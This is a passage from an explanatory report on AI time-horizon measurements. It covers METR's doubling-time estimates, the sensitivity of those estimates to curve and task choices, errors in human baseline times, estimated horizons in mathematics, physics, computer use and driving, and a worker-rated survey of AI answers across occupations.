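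METR also tests only some models. Its list in May had no horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3. A gap in the plot can therefore mean that METR's staff didn't have time to test a model, and an untested model may have had a longer horizon than any METR had published.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) extended the measurements with tasks of up to 200 hours, or five 40-hour working weeks. It reports a doubling time of 3.6 months, with an interval of 2.1 to 4.9. The horizon would grow about tenfold a year at the central estimate, and about fivefold or fiftyfold at the ends of the interval. Two forecasters who both accept METR's result could therefore differ by a factor of ten in their forecasts of the horizon a year ahead.

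The update compared tasks by cost as well as by length. AI succeeded less often on costlier tasks than on cheaper ones that took people equally long, but the doubling times were similar. Length evidently misses part of what makes a task hard, though this seems to affect estimates of AI's ability at a given time more than estimates of how fast it improves. The update also includes tasks that depend on judgement, on which the models remain weaker.

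Press coverage has confused the comparison with earlier results. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of MIT Technology Review coverage, reports that the original plot showed a doubling every four months, but the 2025 paper's figure for the whole period since 2019 was about seven months. Doubling every 3.6 months is nearly twice as fast as doubling every seven, but it would look like almost no change to a reader who took four months as the earlier figure.

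The longest time horizon reported for a named model is roughly a human working week. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) attributes this figure to The Information, which listed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra among the models that had reached it. The figure fits earlier results reasonably well. Starting from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February, a doubling every 3.6 months would give about 46 hours by September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

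It is also more than most people expected, including people close to the data. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, and her 80th percentile was about 40 hours. By early March, after the Opus 4.6 result, she thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative.

### Why small choices move the longest horizons

METR's March 2026 note reports that changing the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes lowered the model's estimated 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9, even though the change improved its record.

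This happened because of the shape of the curve, which has only two adjustable numbers. If a model sometimes fails very easy tasks, the fitted curve has to be shallow, because a steep one would make those failures almost impossible. A shallow curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. With the easy failures removed, the curve could stay high up to longer tasks and then drop more sharply. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, while the 50% horizon shrank.

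Other reasonable curves give similar shifts. Across the alternatives in the note, the 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 35% and their 80% horizons rose by up to 100%. METR also found a mistake in its earlier fitting procedure, a penalty that made all the curves too shallow. Correcting it in March lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

The note compares the curves by leaving out one family of tasks at a time and checking how well each curve predicts the missing results. The best predictions came from a version in which all models share the same slope. Nguyen and Fithian repeated the comparison using 12 measures of accuracy, and the shared slope beat METR's standard method on 11 of them. If the slopes are equal, the 80% horizon is the same fraction of the 50% horizon for every model, so both horizons double at the same pace. METR's plots show very similar trends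 for the two.

The choice of tasks matters even more than the curve. About 15% of the suite is public, so developers could train on it. Leaving out the public tasks changed most models' 50% horizons by only 5% to 10%, but it cut Opus 4.6's by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. This drop of nearly five hours came from a few RE-Bench tasks. Opus 4.6 passed one of them on every attempt, whereas Opus 4.5 had always failed it. Opus 4.6's success may well be genuine, since Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and the model seems to be unusually good at the kind of optimisation they involve.

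METR considers this the main source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction, and its published intervals already include it. Most of the alternative analyses in the note gave results within those intervals, mainly because the intervals are wide.

### When a longer task is not a harder one

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on all 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They estimated each task's difficulty for AI from the pattern of passes and failures, then let the relation between difficulty and human time bend to fit the data.

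Over most of the range, a task's difficulty for AI rose almost in proportion to the logarithm of the time a human needs to complete it. Between about two and 30 minutes, however, difficulty barely rose. Tasks that take a human 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than three-minute tasks, but the next tenfold increase, to five hours, made them much more difficult. The revised model also predicted results on unseen data better than the shared-slope version of METR's curve.

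GPT-4's four-minute horizon lay within the flat stretch, so its successors could multiply their horizons several times with only a modest gain in ability. The models in the table from GPT-5 onwards all have horizons well past 30 minutes, where Nguyen and Fithian's curve is close to METR's straight line. The flat stretch therefore gives little reason to doubt the growth since GPT-5, but more reason to be cautious about comparing the pace of progress in 2023 and 2024 with the pace in 2026.

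Human time also doesn't measure how messy a task is. METR scores its tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, which are features of real work that tidy tests lack. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports an average score of 3.2, with no task above 8. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, no model succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messier half of the tasks in the original paper. An agent with a 12-hour horizon might therefore fail at a much shorter job in a real company if the job had unclear goals or depended on unwritten knowledge.

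This weakens the common inference that AI with a long horizon can replace software engineers. The horizon may still be a good measure of progress on well-specified software tasks, which is all METR claims for it. METR expects horizons for economically valuable work in general to differ by several orders of magnitude. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applies the same method to mathematical programming problems, similarly cautions that its fitted horizons summarize one set of tasks and depend on the human baseline as well as the model.

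### Errors in the human times

Errors in the human times cause errors in every horizon. The March note estimates that 80% of individual baseliner times fall within about a factor of three of the true task length. Averaging reduces the error. If the errors are independent, the geometric mean of four successful attempts would usually be within a factor of about 1.65. Experts' estimates for tasks without baseliner times are less accurate, with 80% falling within a factor of four.

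Such errors do not cancel out, because the tasks recorded as longest are disproportionately those whose lengths someone overestimated, just as the highest scorers in an exam include many who were lucky. The best models' horizons depend on those tasks, so they are probably too high. METR's rough correction would lower them by about 30%, although METR could not rule out anything from no reduction to 60%. A simpler check, treating every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task, lowered recent horizons by only 10% to 15%.

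Leaving out failed human attempts, by contrast, makes AI time horizons too short. METR averages only the successful times, so if one person finishes a task in three hours and three others give up, the task counts as three hours long, though a typical professional would presumably need longer. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) took the failures into account and found that horizons rose by 28% to 47%. Combined with METR's 30% reduction for noise, that would leave horizons at about 90% to 103% of their original values. The two corrections nearly cancel partly by luck, since both are uncertain, but they show that the known errors do not all overstate AI's abilities.

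ErnestScribbler also examined what would happen if METR's baseliners were consistently faster or slower than the people they are meant to represent. An error as large as the typical difference between individuals would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. For Opus 4.6, that gives a range of about 5 to 28 hours, excluding uncertainty from the choice of tasks.

The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. It is much steadier than the horizons because it depends on their ratio. If all the human times are too short by the same factor, h₁ and h₂ are too short by that factor too, and their ratio stays the same. The exponential growth since 2019 is therefore the most reliable part of METR's findings, while the horizon of any one recent model could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

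The recent doubling time is less certain than the long-run one, because an error that grows with task length would distort it more. Suppose METR's times are right for one-minute tasks, but its 16-hour tasks would really take a typical expert 32 hours. Going from one-minute tasks to the longest ones would then take 10.9 doublings instead of 9.9, so the doubling time over the whole period would be only 9% shorter. But if the entire error arose between two hours and 16 hours, the three doublings in that range would really be four, and the doubling time there would be 25% shorter.

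An error of this kind would arise if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest baseliners, because their times would make those tasks look too short. Progress would then be faster than METR reports. METR suspects that it overestimated the length of its longest tasks, which would mean progress is slower than it reports. ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger people had attempted the harder tasks, and has asked METR for the data.

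## Estimating time horizons in mathematics, science, computer use and driving

Few fields have a set of tasks like METR's software tasks, because paying skilled people to attempt hundreds of long tasks is expensive. In July 2025 METR tried a cheaper way to estimate time horizons in other fields. It took nine benchmarks (standard tests for AI) with public scores for many leading models, and combined the scores with whatever information it could find on how long the same tasks take people. This study provides most of the evidence that AI's abilities differ greatly between domains but improve at similar rates.

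### Inferring a horizon from one percentage

METR's software method uses a pass or fail result for each task. Most public results give only one percentage for the whole test, which isn't enough to determine both the time horizon and the slope. A score of 60% could come from a model that passes all the shorter tasks and none of the longer ones, or from a model that passes 60% of tasks at every length.

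METR estimated both numbers where it had scores for individual tasks, or for easy, medium and hard groups. Elsewhere it assumed the average slope from its software tasks, where the log-odds of success fell by about 0.6 with each doubling of task length:

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = 0.6 × log₂(h ÷ t).

The symbols p, t and h mean the same as in METR's software formula. Each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. A computer adjusts h until the average predicted success over all the tasks equals the published score.

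Take an invented test with three tasks, which take people 1, 4 and 16 minutes. The formula gives these horizons for two possible scores, first with METR's slope and then with one twice as steep:

| Score on the test | Horizon if the slope is 0.6 per doubling | Horizon if the slope is 1.2 per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 90% | 77 minutes | 29 minutes |

The assumed slope hardly matters at a score of 60%, because the horizon falls within the range of task lengths, but at 90% the horizon is well beyond the longest task, and how far beyond depends on the slope. METR warns that the method's estimates can be badly wrong when the horizon is far from the typical task length, and recommends the method only when no more detailed scores are available.

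METR tested the shortcut on its own software tasks, for which it also had full results. The shortcut's estimates were usually within 25% of those based on the full results, and always within a factor of two. The check was fairly easy to pass, since the assumed slope came from those same tasks.

The study also corrected for guessing and for human failure. A model that picks at random on a four-option question is right 25% of the time, so METR let the success curve level off at 25% instead of falling to zero. If people often fail a task, the time of those who succeed understates its difficulty. METR therefore used the expected total time people would spend if they tried the task one after another until somebody succeeded. On OSWorld, a test of everyday computer use, people succeeded 72% of the time, so METR counted each task as 38% longer.

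METR didn't apply this second correction to its own software tasks, which it concedes may make software horizons look short beside the others.

### How METR obtained the human times

The human times come from sources ranging from timed attempts to one researcher's rule of thumb. For GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, METR averaged the times that two experts noted for each question. For OSWorld, it used the length of recorded demonstrations. For SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults to repair, annotators estimated how long an engineer who already knows the code would take. METR used newcomers' times for its own tasks, so a model could have a shorter horizon on SWE-bench Verified than on METR's suite without being any worse at the work.

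Thomas Kwa, who led the study, supplied several of the times himself. For MATH, a collection of competition problems, he attempted 28 questions, solved 24 and used his times to estimate how long the rest would take. For the programming puzzles in LiveCodeBench, he assumed 8, 20 and 40 minutes for easy, medium and hard problems, roughly how long similar problems had taken him when he was preparing for job interviews.

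The AIME, an American mathematics contest, shows how much such assumptions can matter. It has 15 questions and lasts three hours. Kwa assumed that the shortest question should take about 5 minutes and the longest about 24, roughly five times as long. His baseline was a person who would get about ten questions right, with a 98% chance on the first and a 10% chance on the last. Dividing 24 minutes by 10% gives four hours, so the last question counts as a four-hour task, which is longer than the contest itself. METR notes that using the best contestants as the baseline would make the tasks, and therefore the AI's horizon, shorter.

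The results below are for the leading models of early to mid-2025.

| Domain | Tests | 50% time horizon | Doubling time | Human data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software tasks | METR's own suite | About 100 minutes | About 4 months | Timed attempts for about 146 of 170 tasks, estimates for the rest |
| Programming puzzles | LiveCodeBench | 50 to 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months | One person's rule of thumb |
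| Mathematics contests | Mock AIME, MATH | 50 to 200 minutes | About 3 months on Mock AIME | Exam time limits; one person's attempts |
| Science questions | GPQA Diamond | 50 to 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months | Two experts' times per question |
| Computer use | OSWorld, WebArena | 40 to 100 times shorter, or about 1 to 3 minutes | Similar to the rows above | Recorded demonstrations |
| Driving | Tesla's Full Self-Driving | Same broad range as software | About 20 months | Distances converted to time at assumed speeds |

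Software was not an unusual domain. Time horizons and growth rates on the programming, mathematics and science tests ranged from below those for software to above them. The horizon for computer use was far shorter than for software but was growing about as fast, while the horizon for driving was growing much more slowly. METR found no domain in which progress was clearly slower than exponential.

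Inaccurate mouse clicks may have caused part of the gap in computer use. OSWorld's developers examined 550 failures and found such clicks in more than 75% of them, often after the AI had planned the right steps. But inaccurate clicks can't explain why models did about as badly on WebArena, where they could read a web page's underlying structure instead of looking at a picture of it.

These tests are not a random sample of human work. They are cheap to run and score, which makes it easy for developers to train models on similar tasks, and people may often build tests in areas where they expect progress soon. The tests barely cover management and nursing, which METR names as the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States. METR had much data on only one domain with a short horizon, OSWorld, so the study could not show whether such domains usually catch up or stay behind.

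### When task length does not predict difficulty

A time horizon is meaningful only if longer tasks are harder for AI, so METR excluded a test if the log-odds of success fell by less than 0.25 per doubling of task length for more than half the models.

Tests of video understanding did not meet this condition. On Video-MME, in which models answer questions about videos, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 81.7% on videos under two minutes and 67.4% on those between 30 minutes and an hour. If typical lengths in the two groups are one minute and 45 minutes, its log-odds of answering correctly fell by only about 0.14 each time video length doubled. METR calculated that the model's success rate would not drop below 50% until videos were more than 1,000 minutes long. This does not mean the model could do a 16-hour job, because a person with a video player can skip to the relevant part and answer in a few minutes.

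To check whether irrelevant footage was hiding an effect of video length, METR ran GPT-4o-mini on CG-Bench, whose 3,000 questions are labeled with the parts of the video needed to answer them. Doubling the length of the relevant parts lowered the success rate by less than one percentage point, an effect too small to distinguish from zero. METR's explanation is that a question about a long video usually takes no more steps to answer than a question about a short one. Debugging a large program, by contrast, takes more steps than debugging a small one, and the model can fail at each step.

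Price predicts a model's success no better than video length does. SWE-Lancer consists of real freelance programming jobs, each with the fee the client paid. OpenAI's o1 was not significantly more likely to succeed on cheap jobs than on expensive ones, which surprised METR because the jobs resemble those in other software tests. A "price horizon" for o1 would therefore mean little, and METR suggests instead reporting the share of the available money that a model earns.

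Task length can also stop predicting difficulty as models improve. On GPQA Diamond, the older GPT-4 Turbo did worse on questions that took experts longer, while the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did almost equally well on short and long ones. One possible reason is that a few questions have mistakes in the answer key. If a model gets everything else right, its remaining failures are unrelated to length, and a horizon fitted to its results can become very long even though the model has gained no new ability. According to OpenAI, by September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had scored 96.0% on GPQA Diamond and five other recent models had scored between 92.6% and 95.3%, so the test is no longer much use for estimating time horizons in science.

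### Mathematics moves past its timed tests

Contest mathematics was close to saturation in 2025, and researchers moved on to harder problems. FrontierMath is a collection of extremely difficult, unpublished problems maintained by Epoch AI. Its hardest level, Tier 4, originally had 48 problems. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the best score was about 5% when Tier 4 launched in July 2025.

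Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro later solved six problems (13%). GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38%. On a revised version of Tier 4, OpenAI reports scores of 83.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has the problems and solutions for 28 of the original 48, which might have given its models an unfair advantage. However, Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems that OpenAI could see and 55% of the 20 that it could not. With so few problems, the difference doesn't mean much in itself, but a model that relied on leaked solutions would probably have done better on the problems OpenAI could see.

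The 97.6% score on FrontierMath can't be converted into a time horizon without human times for the problems, which METR listed as still missing in 2025. The growth rate is slightly easier to estimate, because it depends on the slope (how much the log-odds of success rise with each doubling of the horizon) but not on human times. Going from 5% to 97.6% adds about 6.6 to the log-odds. With a slope of 0.6, this would be 11 doublings in 14 months, or one every five and a half weeks. If the slope were twice as steep, there would have been half as many doublings, or one every two and a half months. Even this slower rate is near the fast end of the range that METR found for mathematics, science and programming in 2025. The revision of the test adds some uncertainty, but hardly enough to turn a rise of this size into a slow one.

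AI has also solved problems that mathematicians had not been able to solve. For more than a decade, the best known result on close pairs of prime numbers was that infinitely many pairs differ by at most 246. Julia Stadlmann recently reduced this to 240, and GPT-6 Astra then helped to reduce it to 186. AI agents have also solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow. Such problems have no human completion time in METR's sense, because nobody had solved them before.

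A 50% time horizon depends on how often AI succeeds on problems chosen in advance, whereas a famous proof shows only what it can do at its best. Models may have failed at many open problems that nobody wrote about. But Tier 4 was a fixed set of problems, and GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of them. AI in mathematics has at least kept pace with AI in software since 2025 and has probably moved ahead.

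### A day's calculation in theoretical physics

Multiple-choice science questions resemble an exam more than a scientist's work. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) instead uses 50 unpublished calculations from specialists in areas ranging from fluid flow to gravitation, each with a definite answer that is hard to guess. GPT-6 Astra, working alone but able to search the web and run programs, got 49 right at an average cost of under $3. Claude Opus 5.5 got 46, and the open-weight DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash got 27.

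One problem concerns a kind of black hole in a four-dimensional spacetime. A published paper gives the calculation for five dimensions. To solve it, a physicist would have to find that paper, adapt the equations, and write a program that handles points where the equations break down. Suvrat Raju, who worked on both the original paper and the new test, needed about a day to adapt his own calculation. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 found the paper but used its five-dimensional formulas unchanged, a mistake an expert would have noticed.

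Chandra and colleagues estimate that a world expert in the right specialty would need about a day or less for a typical problem, and that experts in neighbouring specialties would need considerably longer. Apart from cases like Raju's, nobody timed people on the problems. If a typical problem takes eight hours, METR's formula converts a 98% score into a time horizon of about 700 hours. That figure is meaningless because the test has no problems nearly that long. The one problem GPT-6 Astra failed, which no other model solved either, gave a curve and asked for an equation that would produce it. The intended solution involved some play on the question's wording, so the failure wasn't due to the problem's length.

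The result is better used to check how AI's level in physics compares with its level in software. Press reports put GPT-6 Astra's time horizon in software at roughly 40 hours. With a slope of 0.6 per doubling of task length, that implies about 80% success on eight-hour software tasks, well below the 98% in physics. The physics times are also for people who know the specialty thoroughly, whereas METR times newcomers, who would take longer on the physics problems. So for well-defined calculations, AI was at least as good at theoretical physics as at software in late 2026.

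Chandra and colleagues initially marked several more of GPT-6 Astra's answers wrong, but then found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. The AI's answers matched these solutions once the experts had corrected them. Some experts had used AI to help with their solutions, so a leak of the answers can't be ruled out. Chandra and colleagues also ran each agent only once in each condition. Correcting for these problems would not do much to narrow the gap between 49 correct answers and 27.

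More importantly, the test leaves out choosing a theory and finding a question worth asking about it, which physicists must do before they reach a calculation like this. Its problems mostly extend a known result by known techniques, as a supervisor might ask a new graduate student to do. Chandra and colleagues have the impression from their own work, though they haven't measured it, that agents are poor at choosing theories and questions, and at switching to a related, easier problem when the original proves too hard.

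AI has more room to improve in other branches of science. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 64.6% on Terminal-Bench Science, which tests research workflows in several sciences, up from 22.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra scored 60.3% on LifeSciBench and 37.1% on GeneBench Pro, two biology tests on which it was only slightly better than its predecessor. Without human times or scores for these tests, nobody can tell whether AI is weaker in biology than in physics or the biology tests are harder. The scores are still a reason not to generalize the physics result to all of science.

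### Computer use passes the old human score and meets longer tasks

OSWorld's tasks are short. Ho, in Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI?*, reported that humans took a median of about 112 seconds and succeeded about 73% of the time, while the best AI at the time scored a little over 40%. A later edition, OSWorld-Verified, has since come close to saturation. In June, R&D World (2026) listed scores between 78.7% and 85.4% for five leading models. In August, Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) listed Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% and the best specialised agent at 90.2%.

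AI has surpassed the measured human baseline on this test. However, the people who set that baseline failed more than a quarter of the tasks, and an employer would expect fewer failures from someone who uses the same software every day. The tasks also rarely involve more than one or two programs.

XLANG Lab and its collaborators built a harder successor, *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), with 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent must submit an expenses claim through an old-fashioned company website. It has to read the rules in a PDF, match receipts against emails and bank records, and find missing personal details in an earlier claim. A new email may arrive during the task and change what the claim should contain, and if the evidence is inconsistent, the agent should ask the user before submitting.

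Tasks have about 27 checkpoints on average. An agent's partial score is the average share of checkpoints it passes. Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* charts the completion rate, which counts only tasks on which the agent passes every checkpoint. In June 2026 the best agent, based on Claude Opus 4.8, had a partial score of 54.8% but completed only 20.6% of the tasks. Its runs cost about $72 per task, roughly what a person earning $45 an hour would be paid for the median task.

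Opus 4.8's score on either edition of OSWorld gives a rough time horizon, assuming that every task is of median length and the slope is 0.6 per doubling. Its 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified implies a horizon of about 17 minutes, using the human times from the original OSWorld. Its 20.6% on the newer edition implies about 20 minutes. The similar results are reassuring because the two editions have such different tasks, though the agreement may be partly luck.

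The detailed results of *OSWorld 2.0* fit the time-horizon model less well. By the same calculation, Opus 4.7, which completed up to 18.2% of all the tasks, should have completed nearly 40% of those that take half an hour. But Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 completed only 20% to 24% of the tasks under 45 minutes. Among the tasks that take people less than half an hour, only 11% were easy for agents and 44% were hard, meaning that the average partial score was below 30%. One short task requires closing an advertisement that drifts around the screen. People can do this easily, but an agent works from occasional screenshots and clicks where the advertisement used to be.

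Longer tasks were still generally harder, and no model in the comparison completed a task longer than about two and three-quarter hours. But length clearly predicts difficulty less well here than in METR's software suite, and *OSWorld 2.0* concludes that trends from software apply only partly to computer use.

Inaccurate clicking is no longer the main obstacle for AI agents that use computers. GPT-6 Astra scored 92.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of finding the right item on a screen. In *OSWorld 2.0*, agents could generally carry out individual steps, but they lost track of instructions, missed messages that arrived while they were working, and submitted work without checking it. They spent less than 7% of their effort on noticing and fixing their mistakes.

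Scores have risen since June, but developers report them in ways that are hard to compare. Steel.dev, a company website that collects AI test results, includes these:

| System | Partial score | Completion rate | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.8% | 20.6% | June release, run by the test's developers |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 31.4% | Run by Snorkel AI, which helped to develop the test |
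| Muse Spark 1.3 | 66.9% | 32.0% | August release, run by Meta |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | Not published | August release, offline tasks only, run by OpenAI |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | 41.7% | August release with modified tasks and grading, run by Anthropic |

The partial scores overstate agents' competence, since an expenses claim with most of its fields correct may still be rejected. A completion rate of 32% implies a time horizon of about 40 minutes, and Fable 5.1's 41.7% on its modified version implies about 65 minutes. The software horizon was roughly 40 hours in late 2026, so the computer-use horizon was about 40 to 60 times shorter. In 2025, METR had put the gap at 40 to 100 times.

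So computer use still trails software by roughly the same factor as in early 2025. Its horizon was a minute or two then and has grown about twentyfold or more, while the software horizon has grown by a similar factor. Each of these estimates could easily be off by a factor of two. The completion rate may also be too strict a measure. Two people completed and timed each task while checking it, but that doesn't show how often a typical professional would pass every checkpoint. If people often fail too, the AI's true horizon is longer and the gap is smaller. Even so, the evidence rules out that computer use had caught up, as OSWorld-Verified alone suggested.

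### Driving

Tesla's Full Self-Driving is a driver-assistance system, and the driver must take over when it cannot handle a situation. METR used figures from Tesla FSD Tracker, a website that combines surveys with data from two tracking apps, to find the average distance between these "disengagements". It converted distance into time by assuming speeds of 30 miles an hour in cities and 60 on highways.

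The calculation differs from the one for other domains. If the risk of a disengagement is the same in every minute of driving, and the average time between disengagements is k minutes, the chance of completing a trip of t minutes without one is e^(−t ÷ k). That chance is 50% when

t = k × ln 2.

A car that averages 60 minutes between disengagements has a 50% time horizon of about 42 minutes. Passengers would want a far more reliable car. To complete 99% of hour-long trips without a disengagement, a car would have to average about 100 hours between them.

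Tesla's time horizon grew by about 0.6 doublings a year, or one doubling every 20 months. At that pace, it would have doubled between March 2025 and November 2026, while the software horizon grew more than twentyfold. On METR's trend, driving is the only domain in the study that has clearly fallen behind.

The data behind that trend are weak. Owners may switch the system on only where they expect it to work, and their habits may change as it improves. METR also thinks Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, is probably far ahead of Tesla. Waymo has claimed thousands of miles between interventions since 2017, but METR could not tell what counted as an intervention, and the company does not publish the figures needed to estimate a horizon. The slow growth is therefore evidence about Tesla's system, and may be weak evidence of how fast the best self-driving cars have improved.

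## Asking workers whether AI output would be accepted, across thousands of job tasks

Most tests of AI cover the few kinds of work that are easy to set up and score. To cover many more, MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked workers to judge AI answers to tasks from their own occupations. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) analyses more than 60,000 of these judgements, on 12,078 examples of 6,648 tasks. The workers judged whether a manager would accept each answer without changes. They saw only AI answers, whereas GDPval's graders compared AI work with a professional's.

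### From task statements to ratings

Mertens and colleagues started with 18,786 task statements from O*NET and had GPT-4 estimate whether a text-only language model could cut the time each task takes by more than 10%. GPT-4 selected 11,768 tasks (63%), most of which are only partly text-based. For example, it selected "Train people in computer system use", although much of that work is showing people what to do.

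GPT-5 then turned each statement into six concrete examples of up to about 150 words. It checked that each example represented a meaningful part of the task, needed only a written answer and contained all the necessary information. If an example failed, GPT-5 wrote another, up to ten times. The researchers dropped 232 tasks that still had too few valid examples.

The 41 models in the study came out between June 2023 and August 2025. All received the same instructions, including a 700-word limit. For each example, one worker rated answers from five of the models without being told that AI had written them.

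FutureTech recruited the workers through Prolific, an online platform for paid surveys. They had to live in the United States and have at least six months' experience in the occupation, far less than the four years GDPval required. Before rating an example, they confirmed that it was realistic and representative of the task. The researchers discarded about 35% of the data because of failed attention checks, implausible time estimates, contradictory answers and similar problems.

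In one five-minute example, a restaurant's till has just stopped working, and the worker must write three separate bills for a table of five. The bills involve different taxes on food and alcohol, a gift card, and a half-price plate of calamari shared between two of the bills. The calamari costs $6 after the discount, so each of those two bills should include $3. One model put the full $6 on both, overcharging each by $3.24 including tax. Another model got all three totals right.

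### What the scores mean

Workers rated each answer from 1 to 9 according to how a hypothetical manager would see it. A score of 1 to 3 meant that someone would have to redo most or all of the work. An answer scoring 4 to 6 was useful but needed editing. From 7 upwards, the manager would accept it without changes:

| Threshold | Meaning | Share of all answers that reached it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 or higher | Minimally sufficient | 60% |
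| 8 or higher | At least as good as an average worker's | 49.7% |
| 9 | Better than an average worker's | 27% |

The study's main threshold, a score of 7, is well below expert performance. A rough comparison with GDPval can be made by counting a 9 as a win over the average worker, an 8 as a tie and anything lower as a loss. By that count, the models won 27% of the time, tied 23% and lost 50%. Two equally good workers who tied that often would each win or tie 61% of the time, compared with 50% for the models. The 41 models as a group therefore fell short of an average worker, although some of them are small or outdated.

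Workers compared the AI's answers with an average worker's from memory. Nobody wrote human answers to the same examples for them to rate, so the survey has no human baseline. An AI that scores 7 or higher 70% of the time would be close to colleagues who do so 80% of the time, but far behind colleagues who do so 98% of the time.

### Differences between job families

O*NET groups occupations into job families. The share of minimally sufficient answers ranged from 49.8% in legal work to 69.0% in installation, maintenance and repair. More detailed results from an earlier stage of the survey, with 17,205 ratings, include these families:

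| Job family | Ratings | Minimally sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | 250 | 46.8% |
| Management | 1,920 | 52.7% |
| Computer and mathematical | 1,955 | 55.9% |
| Business and financial operations | 1,475 | 56.7% |
| Office and administrative support | 1,865 | 63.2% |
| Healthcare practitioners and technical | 1,395 | 65.9% |
| Construction and extraction | 210 | 71.0% |
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 120 | 72.5% |

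Apart from construction, the two extremes had the fewest ratings of these eight, and they moved towards the middle as the survey grew. The 120 ratings for installation and repair covered only about 24 examples, because each example had five answers. Their standard error was at least 4 percentage points, and perhaps 9 if the five ratings of an example tended to agree.

Part of the remaining difference probably comes from the tasks and the raters. A mechanic's written work may be easier than a lawyer's, and lawyers may set a higher standard for what a manager would accept. The study also excluded tasks that GPT-4 classified as ones a language model could not help with. Those tasks make up most of repair work, so the 69% figure is weak evidence of how close AI is to replacing a mechanic. Removing the hardest tasks for AI from every job family may also have made the families look more alike than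 they are.

Mertens and colleagues checked whether models improved at similar rates across the families by comparing models from 2023 and 2024 with models from 2025, using only tasks that both groups had attempted. The improvement was similar in most families. It differed in some, even where their tasks were about equally long, perhaps because the work has a different structure.

In small families, this comparison would miss large differences. If the number of legal ratings grew in proportion to the whole survey, to about 880, the estimated improvement in legal work would have a standard error of about 3.4 percentage points, even if all the ratings were independent. The average improvement across the survey was about 9 points for a 90-minute task. If the estimate for legal work matched that average, the true figure could still be anywhere from about 2 to 16 points. The result is therefore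 decent evidence that the large families improved together, but weak evidence about the small ones.

### Crashing waves and rising tides

Mertens and colleagues place AI progress on a continuum from a "crashing wave" to a "rising tide". In a crashing wave, AI goes quickly from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding on a narrow set of tasks. In a rising tide, it improves gradually on a broad range of tasks at once. In *How will AI automation hit*, Murray quotes Mertens comparing the two patterns to standing on a beach, where a wave would knock a few people over but a tide rises around everyone.

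Their main evidence for a tide is that longer tasks were only slightly harder for AI. The log-odds of an acceptable answer fell by 0.27 for each tenfold increase in the time a person would need, which would lower a 60% success rate by 6.6 percentage points.

The table shows why such a flat slope matters by comparing the survey's slope of 0.27 per tenfold increase in task length with an invented, very steep slope of 6. In both cases, AI starts with a 50% success rate on one-hour tasks and improves until it does ten-hour tasks as well as it used to do one-hour tasks.

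| Human time | Success before and after, steep slope | Success before and after, flat slope |
|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 99.8%, then almost 100% | 57%, then 63% |
| 3.2 hours | 5%, then 95% | 47%, then 53% |
| 100 hours | Almost 0%, then 0.2% | 37%, then 43% |

With the steep slope, people whose tasks take about three hours would see AI go from useless to reliable, while everyone else would notice almost no change. With the flat slope, success would rise by six or seven percentage points at every task length. Mertens and colleagues calculate a slope of 1.08 for METR's software tasks, which they consider closer to a wave. At that slope, success on the 3.2-hour task would rise from 37% to 63%, considerably faster than in the survey but not a sudden change from failure to success.

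The survey's newer models also did better than its older ones, by about the same amount at every task length. Models with more than 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) beat smaller ones by about 10 points on five-minute tasks but only 6 points on 24-hour tasks. Many of the newer models are also large, but when the researchers separated the effects of size and release date, newer models kept most of their advantage.

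However, task length is only one way to pick out a narrow set of tasks. Suppose 100 tasks each take a person 90 minutes, and AI always succeeds on 60 of them and always fails on the other 40. A year later, it always succeeds on 70. The average success rate has risen only from 60% to 70%, but AI has gone from always failing to always succeeding on ten tasks. A worker who does one of those ten tasks all day would experience this abrupt change as a wave.

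The survey cannot rule this out, because it has only one answer per model for each example and no success rate for any single task. METR's repeated runs show that AI can be this consistent on software tasks of similar length. So the flat slope is evidence against waves that affect all tasks of a certain length at once, but it doesn't show how abruptly AI takes over an individual task, which matters more to the person doing it.

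### The pace and the projection to 2030

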